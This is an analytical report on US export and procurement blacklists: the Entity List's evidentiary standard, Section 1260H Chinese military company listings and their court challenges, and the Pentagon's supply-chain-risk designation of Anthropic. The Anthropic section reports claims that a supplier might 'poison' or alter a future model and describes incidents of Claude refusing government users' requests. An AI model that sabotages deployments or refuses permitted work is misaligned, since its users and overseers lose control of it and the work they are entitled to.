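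A translation company in Shanghai might have hundreds of civilian customers and one military customer, an army logistics unit that provides 1 percent of its revenue. The committee could use the contract to prove the sale beyond reasonable doubt, but it would still have to decide whether the sale is contrary to American interests. The regulation sets no minimum size for such a sale. In September 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Suochen for developing engineering software for "key customers in the Chinese military-industrial complex". The translation company's one small contract is a weaker case, but the committee could still list the company. A higher standard of proof would not protect it, because the word "contrary" is broad enough to cover a small sale.

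If army engineers cite a Hangzhou laboratory's papers on image recognition, and the laboratory has no military contracts, funding or co-authors, the citations are specific facts, but only about what the army reads. On their own they should fail the test, because otherwise almost any foreign laboratory that publishes useful work would meet it. Joint papers with army researchers would be stronger evidence.

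The laboratory might still be listed, however. BIS listed the aerospace institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a similarly indirect link, its "connections to companies" that support China's high-altitude balloon program. If the committee did rely on citations, the laboratory might be told only that it was advancing military modernization, and it would not know what to rebut. A listing also would not stop the army from reading the papers.

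Suppose a developer in Singapore buys servers from a reseller, and American officials discover that the reseller has smuggled Nvidia chips into China. The reseller clearly meets the test. The developer's case depends largely on what it knew. If shipping records and one ambiguous message suggest a 30 percent chance that it was part of the scheme, a civil court would not hold it liable. The committee could still list it as a significant risk, as it did with NetForward, citing the regulation's example of conduct that risks violating the export rules. The developer could reduce the risk by dropping the reseller and opening its data center to inspection. This is the only one of the three cases in which the low standard of proof probably decides the outcome.

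### Whether the bar is too low

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the test in 2008 mainly by comparing the Entity List with other tools. Licensing rules for a whole country or type of product burden companies that have done nothing wrong. A temporary denial order, which cuts a party off from exports, requires an imminent violation. The Unverified List, for parties that officials could not check, does not require a license, so BIS cannot use it to review sales in advance. Adding a company to the Entity List lets BIS review sales to just that company before they happen. BIS also argued that nobody could describe in advance every action that might harm American interests.

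The case for preventive listing depends on how the harms of the two possible mistakes compare. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a dangerous company off the list, *D* the damage from listing a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the company is dangerous. Listing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). If *H* and *D* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, so the company must be more likely than not to be dangerous. If *H* is four times *D*, the threshold is 20 percent. A low threshold makes sense when failing to list a company could send thousands of advanced chips to an army. But *H* should include only the harm that listing would prevent. If a company can change its name and carry on, as Tenco did, *H* is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

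Secrecy and speed are the other usual reasons. If BIS could act only on evidence it was willing to publish, it would have to ignore much of its intelligence or expose the sources. A company that knew a listing was coming could also stock up on the goods it was about to lose. When BIS refused to give advance notice in 2008, it instead argued that companies can ask for removal later, which seems a weaker reason.

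The test also has supporters outside government. Global Labor Justice, the Human Trafficking Legal Center and the Uyghur Human Rights Project filed a brief supporting the government in the Esquel case. In Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*, its staff attorney Spencer Nelson welcomed the court's refusal to second-guess the listing. He called the ruling a warning that companies profiting from forced labor could lose access to American markets and technology. Outsiders have great difficulty investigating labor conditions in Xinjiang, so requiring courtroom proof would presumably protect many companies that do use forced labor.

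Esquel and its lawyer James Tysse made the opposing case (Akin Gump, *NLJ Quotes James Tysse Argument in Entity List Case for Textile Co*, 2022). Esquel said that it had offered clean audits and that BIS had disregarded them. It told the court that the listing had damaged its reputation, reduced its market share and forced layoffs. Walton wrote that he was "not unsympathetic" to these claims, but he ruled against the company. In July 2021, a year after the listing, the committee was willing to remove the mill from the list on certain conditions. That is some evidence of a problem, although the conditions mean that it was not an admission of error.

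BIS defends a listing as a precaution, which can reasonably rest on thin evidence. Esquel described something closer to a punishment, and a presumption of denial that lasts for years is hard to distinguish from one. The need for speed and surprise justifies acting on incomplete evidence, but not keeping a company listed for years without telling it the substance of the accusation, since by then there is no surprise left to protect. BIS could give listed companies an unclassified summary, and the committee could be required to vote again after a year to keep each entry.

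The present rules instead make it harder to remove a name than to add one. BIS could fairly defend the unanimity rule by saying that it cannot recall goods once they have shipped, so a mistaken removal may be worse than a mistaken delay. But that does not justify withholding the summary.

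## How the Pentagon decides that a company is a Chinese military company

The Pentagon can name a company a "Chinese military company" without showing that it ever supplied the Chinese army. Section 1260H also covers companies with close ties to certain ministries and companies that receive some kinds of state aid. A company on this list, unlike one on the Entity List, can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Pentagon then has to give a judge the file behind its decision. In August 2026, judges ruled against the Pentagon, in whole or in part, in three of these lawsuits within 12 days. Their opinions describe what some of the files contained.

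### The definition

Every year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of the Chinese military companies that he determines are "operating directly or indirectly in the United States". He needs no vote from other departments. Since December 2024 he has also had to publish a reason for listing each company.

To be listed, a company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, which almost every business does. It must also fit at least one of the definition's two branches.

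Under the first branch, a company fits if one of a set of Chinese state bodies directly or indirectly owns, controls or beneficially owns it. (A beneficial owner has the benefit of shares that someone else may hold on paper.) A company also fits if it is "affiliated with" one of these bodies or acts as its agent, even unofficially. The clause sets no minimum shareholding. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted it in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a suit by a Chinese company that does research for drugmakers.

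Some of the state bodies are the ones a reader would expect, such as the army, the police and the Ministry of State Security. Three others supervise large parts of Chinese industry:

- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and internet companies
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's holdings in state-owned enterprises
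- the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which coordinates weapons research and supervises some universities

"Affiliated with" is the widest of the relationships. Congress added it to this branch in December 2024, and the statute defines it as "in close formal or informal association". MIIT therefore doesn't need any power over a company for the two to be affiliated. The word "indirectly" widens the test further, because the Pentagon can rely on a company's association with a second organization that is itself close to a state body. The main limit is the word "close", but the definition sets no threshold for it. A cloud company that helped MIIT write a technical standard would certainly have a formal association with the ministry, and the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether that association was close.

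The second branch covers any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, a case about a drone maker, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) set out several ways to qualify. One is knowingly receiving help from the Chinese government through science and technology programs that China's military industrial planners started. Another is affiliation with MIIT, which also counts under the first branch. The Pentagon also relies on whether a company is located in, or has ties to, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, and on the title "Single Champion", which the Chinese government gives to selected manufacturers.

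In most of these examples the help goes from the state to the company. A company that took a qualifying subsidy and sold only to hobbyists could therefore meet the definition of a contributor, unless the law also requires an actual contribution. The courts have not settled whether it does. Judge Paul Friedman, who heard the first suits under the present law, held in 2025 that contribution is a separate requirement. Both sides in the drone case agreed with that reading, so Garcia assumed it was correct without deciding the question. If another court rejects it, the second branch becomes much wider.

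Congress has broadened the definition repeatedly. In 1998 it asked for a list of companies that the Chinese army owned or controlled, along with companies the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified. By 2004 it had concluded that this list missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization", and it added companies linked to government ministries. The 2021 law added military-civil fusion contributors, and the 2024 amendments lengthened the list of state bodies. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a list of firms the army owns will leave out many that matter if the army also draws on private firms' technology.

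James Tysse, who had argued Esquel's Entity List case, made the opposite point as a lawyer for Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars. He told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that the government's reading would cover "essentially any technology companies operating in China, even American ones". He was speaking for a client, but the drone case supports his point somewhat. The Pentagon had relied on a government title held by 1,636 technology centers, and the drone maker DJI alleged that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had it too.

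### What Congress has attached to the list

In 2021 a listing had no immediate legal effect. Congress has since tied restrictions in other laws to the list, mostly limits on what federal departments may buy. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, covers most of the restrictions below, and the courts described the rest.

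| In force | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Since 2024 | The Department of Homeland Security may not spend its funds on contracts with listed companies, or on grants or loans to them |
| Since 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or a firm that it controls |
| Since the end of June 2026 | The Pentagon may not contract with a company whose lobbyists also work for a listed company |
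| From 18 December 2026 | The Pentagon may not buy 3D printers from listed companies, apart from some intelligence and electronic warfare uses |
| From 30 June 2027 | The Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include those of a listed company |
| 2026 to 2029 | The Pentagon must cut the share of its computers and printers that come from listed companies from at most 90 percent to zero |

The Energy Department is barred from giving listed companies certain grants, contracts and loans, and Pentagon contractors cannot use listed companies' AI models in their contract work without a waiver. A company that deals in biotechnology also risks a wider federal ban, because a 1260H listing is one of the two conditions for naming it a "biotechnology company of concern".

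The ban on products could affect many more firms than the contract ban, since few listed companies sell to the Pentagon directly. WilmerHale reads the law as exempting components from the product ban, but Kobes and colleagues think it "remains to be seen" how the regulations will treat components and subcomponents. A contractor that misjudges what the ban covers could be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money.

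Under the lobbying rule, if a lobbying firm represents a listed company such as Alibaba, the Pentagon may not contract with the firm's other clients, or with those clients' parents and subsidiaries. A large Washington firm usually has many defense contractors as clients, so it will drop the listed company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Elise Stefanik, a member of the House intelligence committee, urged the Pentagon in June to enforce the rule strictly. They said contractors should not share lobbyists with companies "executing the military ambitions of the Chinese Communist Party".

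### Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu

The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging service and develops AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies on 7 January 2025. It did not publish a reason. Tencent called the listing "clearly a mistake" and said it was not a military company or supplier.

When the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, the reasons it had to give were much the same for both companies and for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba and Baidu had also been on a February list that was withdrawn. According to Kobes and colleagues, the Pentagon cited indirect affiliation with SASAC and contributions to military-civil fusion through projects with MIIT. The published reasons do not identify the projects or the organization through which each company is affiliated with SASAC.

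Alibaba denies any military ties. It says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, and that it isn't "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Only the second statement contradicts the Pentagon, which did not accuse Alibaba of selling to the army. Alibaba also told the court that its shareholders are diverse and include J.P. Morgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. That would help against a claim that the state owns Alibaba, but the Pentagon's stated ground is affiliation, and a company can be affiliated no matter who its shareholders are.

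Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models, said there was no basis for its listing. BYD said the same.

The Pentagon has not published its reports on the three AI companies, so outsiders can't check its reasons for listing them. But it has had to defend such reports on five other companies in court, and those cases show the kind of evidence it uses.

### Five files in court

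Xiaomi, the phone maker, and Luokung, a digital mapping company, won their cases in 2021 under the older 1998 statute. The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi was mainly that the company was investing in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare, and that its founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021). He read "affiliated with", which the older statute left undefined, as requiring effective control or common ownership, and neither fact came close to showing either. He blocked Luokung's listing two months later, and the Pentagon removed both companies from its list.

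Those wins are now weak precedents for Alibaba, because "close formal or informal association" is a far looser test than common ownership, and a court can't replace Congress's definition with its own.

Hesai lost the first ruling in its challenge to the designation in July 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that Judge Friedman found sufficient evidence that Hesai contributes to the defense industrial base. That evidence included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group, a state company founded to supply electronics to the Chinese military. The Pentagon had added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment, blaming an "administrative error", and Friedman allowed it as evidence.

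DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, lost before the same judge two months later. The Pentagon's public evidence of state assistance began with DJI's recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" in December 2020 by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The Pentagon counted the agency as part of the military planning apparatus because it does economic planning for a defense mobilization body and is connected to the commission that commands the armed forces. DJI did not dispute that description. The Pentagon then cited a news article that described tax breaks, cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan and other support for such centers, and concluded that DJI was receiving this help.

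DJI replied that the article showed only which benefits it was eligible for. On appeal in August 2026, Garcia accepted the Pentagon's inference, reasoning that the article described benefits that centers enjoy and that companies generally use a preferential tax rate if they can get one. He gave no weight to a statement by DJI's lawyers that the company had never received assistance through the title.

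But Garcia reversed Friedman on whether DJI "contributes" to the defense industrial base. Officials had blacked out everything except the heading in the section of the Pentagon's report on this question. Friedman had upheld the finding anyway, using facts from other parts of the report and arguments from government lawyers. Garcia held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. He sent the question back to Friedman, who can read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

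The Pentagon's file on WuXi AppTec was the weakest of those that courts have examined since Congress rewrote the law. The company had met Pentagon officials in August 2024, answered their follow-up questions in writing and stayed off the January 2025 list. After the law changed, it asked for another meeting. While it waited, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Congress in October 2025 that WuXi should be listed. WuXi did not know this when the meeting took place in November. When the Pentagon listed the company in June 2026, its public explanation was a single sentence about SASAC, SASTIND and the army. WuXi first saw the internal report behind that sentence, dated 29 May, after it sued.

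The report gave three grounds, and the government argued that any one was enough. *药明康德挑战1260H认定获得“阶段性胜利”* (陈, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, describes what Boasberg found when he compared each ground with its supporting documents.

- **Ownership by SASAC.** The Pentagon wrote that a fund of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker that SASAC oversees, held 5.32 percent of WuXi. The figure was really the share of the fund's own assets that it had invested in WuXi. WuXi put the fund's stake in the company at about 0.001 percent, roughly 5,000 times smaller.
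- **Affiliation with SASTIND.** The Pentagon cited studies that it said WuXi had conducted with universities under SASTIND's supervision. Its source was a government table of approvals for research on human genetic material. The table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries as outside laboratories, and the applicants were mostly multinational drugmakers.
- **Affiliation with the army.** The Pentagon cited one study by a WuXi subsidiary with the army's General Hospital. The applicant in the table was Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. The hospital was the medical site, and the subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

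On 7 August Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the suit continued, finding that the Pentagon's justifications "stray from the record". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarized the opinion as finding all three grounds factually deficient. The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November. Zhang (2026) reports in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the removal was "without prejudice to relisting", and cites experts who see it as proof that Washington's national security claims lack a factual basis. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one case, because the errors in WuXi's report came from misreading particular documents, and the DJI report held up on the one finding whose evidence the appeals court could read. Still, the Pentagon got basic facts about WuXi wrong despite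 nearly two years of contact with the company, which is a reason to be cautious about the one-line explanations for companies it may know less well.

### What "substantial evidence" means

Courts uphold the Pentagon's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate for the conclusion, even if the judge would have concluded something else. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this requirement "undemanding", and courts defer even more when national security is involved.

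Suppose ten careful people read the article about technology centers. Three conclude that DJI receives the subsidies, and seven conclude that it is only eligible for them. In an ordinary civil trial, the seven would probably win. Under substantial evidence review, a judge would probably uphold the Pentagon, because a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion as the three. In the WuXi case, all ten would agree that the Pentagon had made a mistake once someone explained that 5.32 percent was a share of the fund. Judges applying this standard therefore correct plain errors of fact but let many weak inferences stand.

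Even a strong finding may show little about whether a company serves the Chinese army, because the statute sets a different test. In its public case that DJI receives assistance, the Pentagon argues that a planning agency gave DJI a title, that the agency is part of the military planning apparatus, that the title brings subsidies, and that DJI gets them. A court can accept all four steps without learning whether any soldier has flown a DJI drone. The contribution finding would come closer to that question, but its reasons are classified. A court that upholds a listing has found only that the Pentagon could reasonably fit the company into Congress's definition, not that the company serves the army.

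A company's victory in court is also limited, because the Pentagon may list it again with a better-drafted case. Boasberg ruled on the Pentagon's explanation and did not find that WuXi has no military ties. EconoTimes reports in *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) that he left the Pentagon free to list the company again if it explained its evidence accurately. The Pentagon has changed its reasons for listing a company during litigation before. In October 2024, with Hesai's first suit under way, it took the company off the list and put it back at once with a new justification. By the time DJI's appeal over the January 2025 list was decided, the Pentagon had listed DJI again with new reasons, including affiliation with MIIT and the People's Armed Police.

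Even so, this kind of court review protects a listed company much more than review of Entity List decisions does. WilmerHale wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon had so far defended its 1260H decisions successfully, but by late August that was no longer true. In the Esquel case, which concerned the Entity List, the D.C. Circuit would not weigh the evidence.

### Notice before a listing

Hesai won its appeal on a different argument, that the Pentagon should have heard from the company before listing it. Garcia (2026) applied the "stigma-plus" doctrine in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. Under this doctrine, damage to reputation creates a constitutional right to a hearing only if it is combined with the loss of a legal right.

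The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case. A police chief had put up notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away her right to buy what other residents could buy, so the Court held that she should have had notice and a chance to reply. In Garcia's view, a 1260H listing similarly damages a company's reputation and shuts it out of federal contracts that others may seek. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but Garcia held that losing the right to be considered was enough.

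Before making a final decision to list a company, the Pentagon must now notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Pentagon can still withhold classified evidence. It had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their state ties by spinning off assets or concealing their owners. This is a serious concern in general, because some firms change their names easily, but it was a weak argument against Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list. Garcia left room for the Pentagon to delay notice if it can show a specific need in a particular case.

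DJI had lost on the same constitutional clause four days earlier. Its lawyers had argued only that the listing shut the company out of its entire trade, but DJI itself said it was still the market leader. The two results depended on which theory the lawyers chose, so other listed companies will presumably use Hesai's argument.

Tysse thinks that the ruling could affect similar government lists. The liquor notices look much like the Entity List, which also identifies buyers that sellers may not supply. No court has yet extended the ruling to such lists, and a foreign company with little presence in the United States would first have to show that the Constitution protects it. Hesai has an American subsidiary, which was a party to its suit.

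### Where Alibaba's case stands

Alibaba sued in federal court in San Jose, California, on 23 June 2026, asking Judge Eumi Lee to take it off the list. A week later, on the day the lobbying rule took effect, it asked her to suspend that rule. All of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, had withdrawn within weeks of the listing. Alibaba argued that the rule violated its freedom of speech because no established lobbying firm would give up its Pentagon contractor clients to represent one Chinese company.

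Both sides had agreed to the order of 5 July. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026), Lee told the Pentagon not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, but only for the purposes of the lobbying rule. The order would last until she decided Alibaba's motion or 60 days after the hearing, whichever came first. The Pentagon maintained that the rule was constitutional but accepted the pause to give the court time.

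On 26 October Lee decided the motion in Alibaba's favor. Her preliminary injunction bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they, their parents or their subsidiaries do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. This lets Alibaba hire people in Washington to argue against its listing. The injunction does not strike down the rule for other listed companies, and two BYD subsidiaries had already brought their own challenge in September. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at Morningstar, called the injunction "a symbolic and procedural win" in Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). She expects little financial effect because Alibaba does very little business in the United States.

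Lee left the main claim, removal from the list, for a separate decision. If any one of the Pentagon's stated grounds is enough to keep a company on the list, as the Pentagon argued in WuXi's case, Alibaba will have to defeat both the SASAC and the MIIT grounds. The outcome would then depend largely on the internal report. The court would probably reject a ground based on a misread document, like the one about WuXi's shareholder, and uphold one based on a loose but reasonable inference, like the one about DJI's subsidies.

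Alibaba may also argue that it had no chance to answer the evidence before June. The Hesai ruling would support that argument, but D.C. Circuit decisions do not bind Lee, a federal judge in California. Lee could interpret the Constitution's requirements differently, which would leave the Pentagon working under two sets of rules.

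## When the designated company is American: Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic is an American company that the Entity List and the 1260H list could not cover. It had refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued over both designations. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August that one was unlawful retaliation, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its work.

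### From contract to designation

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts a largely undisputed history. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded those limits as a security risk before 2026.

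In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

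Both sides also argued in public. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since using the act would have treated a company he called a risk as essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

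The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Michael did not write the four-page risk memo until 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.

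### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls section 4713 "rarely used" and describes it as a law against sabotage by hostile actors. Small differences between the two statutes' definitions of supply-chain risk turned out to matter a great deal.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
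| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | The same, plus extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | National security systems | The information technology that the act covers |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
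| Required steps | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; explain this to Congress. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Make the same two written findings; give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
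| What a designation forbids | Supplying national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for its work, as the determination specifies |
| Where to sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Neither law bars contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Hegseth had no statutory basis for telling military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, lists further assurances from the Justice Department that, under section 3252, contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and could use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that last use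 only under some other authority.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while her case continued. In the other suit, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

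Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had written the Esquel opinion on the Entity List, wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

**Motive.** Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Katsas, interpreting the words "any person", found no requirement of bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes his definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant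 or allow"). What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson read the same statute as directed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

Because the wording differs, Lin and Katsas could both be right about the definitions. Henderson and Katsas could not.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Lin found nothing in the government's file showing how it could do so. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test every new version before approving it. The government then stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded,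 however, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

Katsas started from the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. He concluded that this left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

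Lin had considered much the same incidents and given them little weight. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but better evidence that the Pentagon couldn't be sure what Claude would do, which was the relevant question under Katsas's reading.

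**Free speech.** To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness", and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

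Lin rejected both arguments. Michael's own memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for two years without complaint. She saw the continuing talks as a sign that the Pentagon still wanted a deal and did not really fear a saboteur.

Katsas found no violation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the designation together with the President's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the order and the ban went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

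Anthropic had no chance to answer Michael's memo before the Pentagon acted on it. Katsas thought it was enough to give prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards. Lin found no urgency that could excuse the delay, and relied partly on the Hesai ruling, in which another panel of the D.C. Circuit had required notice before a 1260H listing. She also thought that with earlier notice, Anthropic could quickly have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models.

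Lin found further faults in the section 3252 procedure. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress also left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

### Can an openly stated limit be a supply-chain risk?

The Pentagon's best argument is that when a model refuses a task during an operation, the failure is the same for the user whether an enemy planted a fault or the manufacturer objected on ethical grounds. Congress also had the older law, which uses the word "adversary", as a model in 2018, but wrote "any person" instead.

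A supplier's opinions also matter more for AI than for ordinary software. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values, and Katsas quotes Amodei's description of a model with an "identity, character, values, and personality". A buyer cannot determine those values by inspecting the model's parameters. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". If a company refuses to accept certain uses in a contract, that is some evidence of how its next model will behave. The Pentagon can't solve the problem just by letting its own contract lapse, because the products it buys from other contractors may also contain Claude.

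Anthropic's best argument is that supply-chain laws deal with dangers the buyer can't see. A supplier that announces a limit hasn't hidden it, and a buyer who dislikes the limit can go elsewhere. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so, and Anthropic conceded this at the start of its brief. On this view, the statute should have ruled out the designation, because it requires that less intrusive measures be unavailable and the Pentagon could have changed suppliers.

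It is also unclear how far the majority's reading extends, since software licenses routinely restrict use. CCIA quotes Henderson's objection that a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues from the legislative history that Congress had in mind a different sort of threat from the one the majority drew from a dictionary.

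Suppose a company sells satellite maps to the army under a license that forbids using them over American cities. An officer who ignores the license breaches a contract, but the map still works. If the company instead blurs the cities before delivery, the map lacks a function the army wants. The majority's reading plausibly covers the blurring, because it is a design choice that denies a function. It is much harder to see how the license alone could be a risk to the map.

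Lin found that Anthropic's two limits existed only as license terms. The company could not enforce them technically on Pentagon systems or see how the military used Claude. Katsas's conclusion therefore depends on a prediction that Anthropic might build the limits into a later version. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The prediction has some basis, since Anthropic trains other prohibitions into Claude, such as the one on making biological weapons.

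It is unclear whether the risk would have gone away if Anthropic had signed. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the refusal was "the impetus for the determination", which suggests that it would have. But the government told Lin that it worried about hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which suggests that it would not. If signing would have removed the risk, the dispute looks like one over contract terms; if not, the refusal is a weak reason for the designation. The government could coherently answer that a signature is evidence of a supplier's intentions, so it lowers the risk without removing it. But buyers normally handle such doubts by testing the product and keeping the right to cancel, and the Pentagon could do both.

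Katsas's reading of "any person" is therefore defensible on the text. The government's case seems harder to make on the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The majority answered such arguments largely by addressing who should decide, writing that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

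### Effects on Anthropic, contractors and rivals

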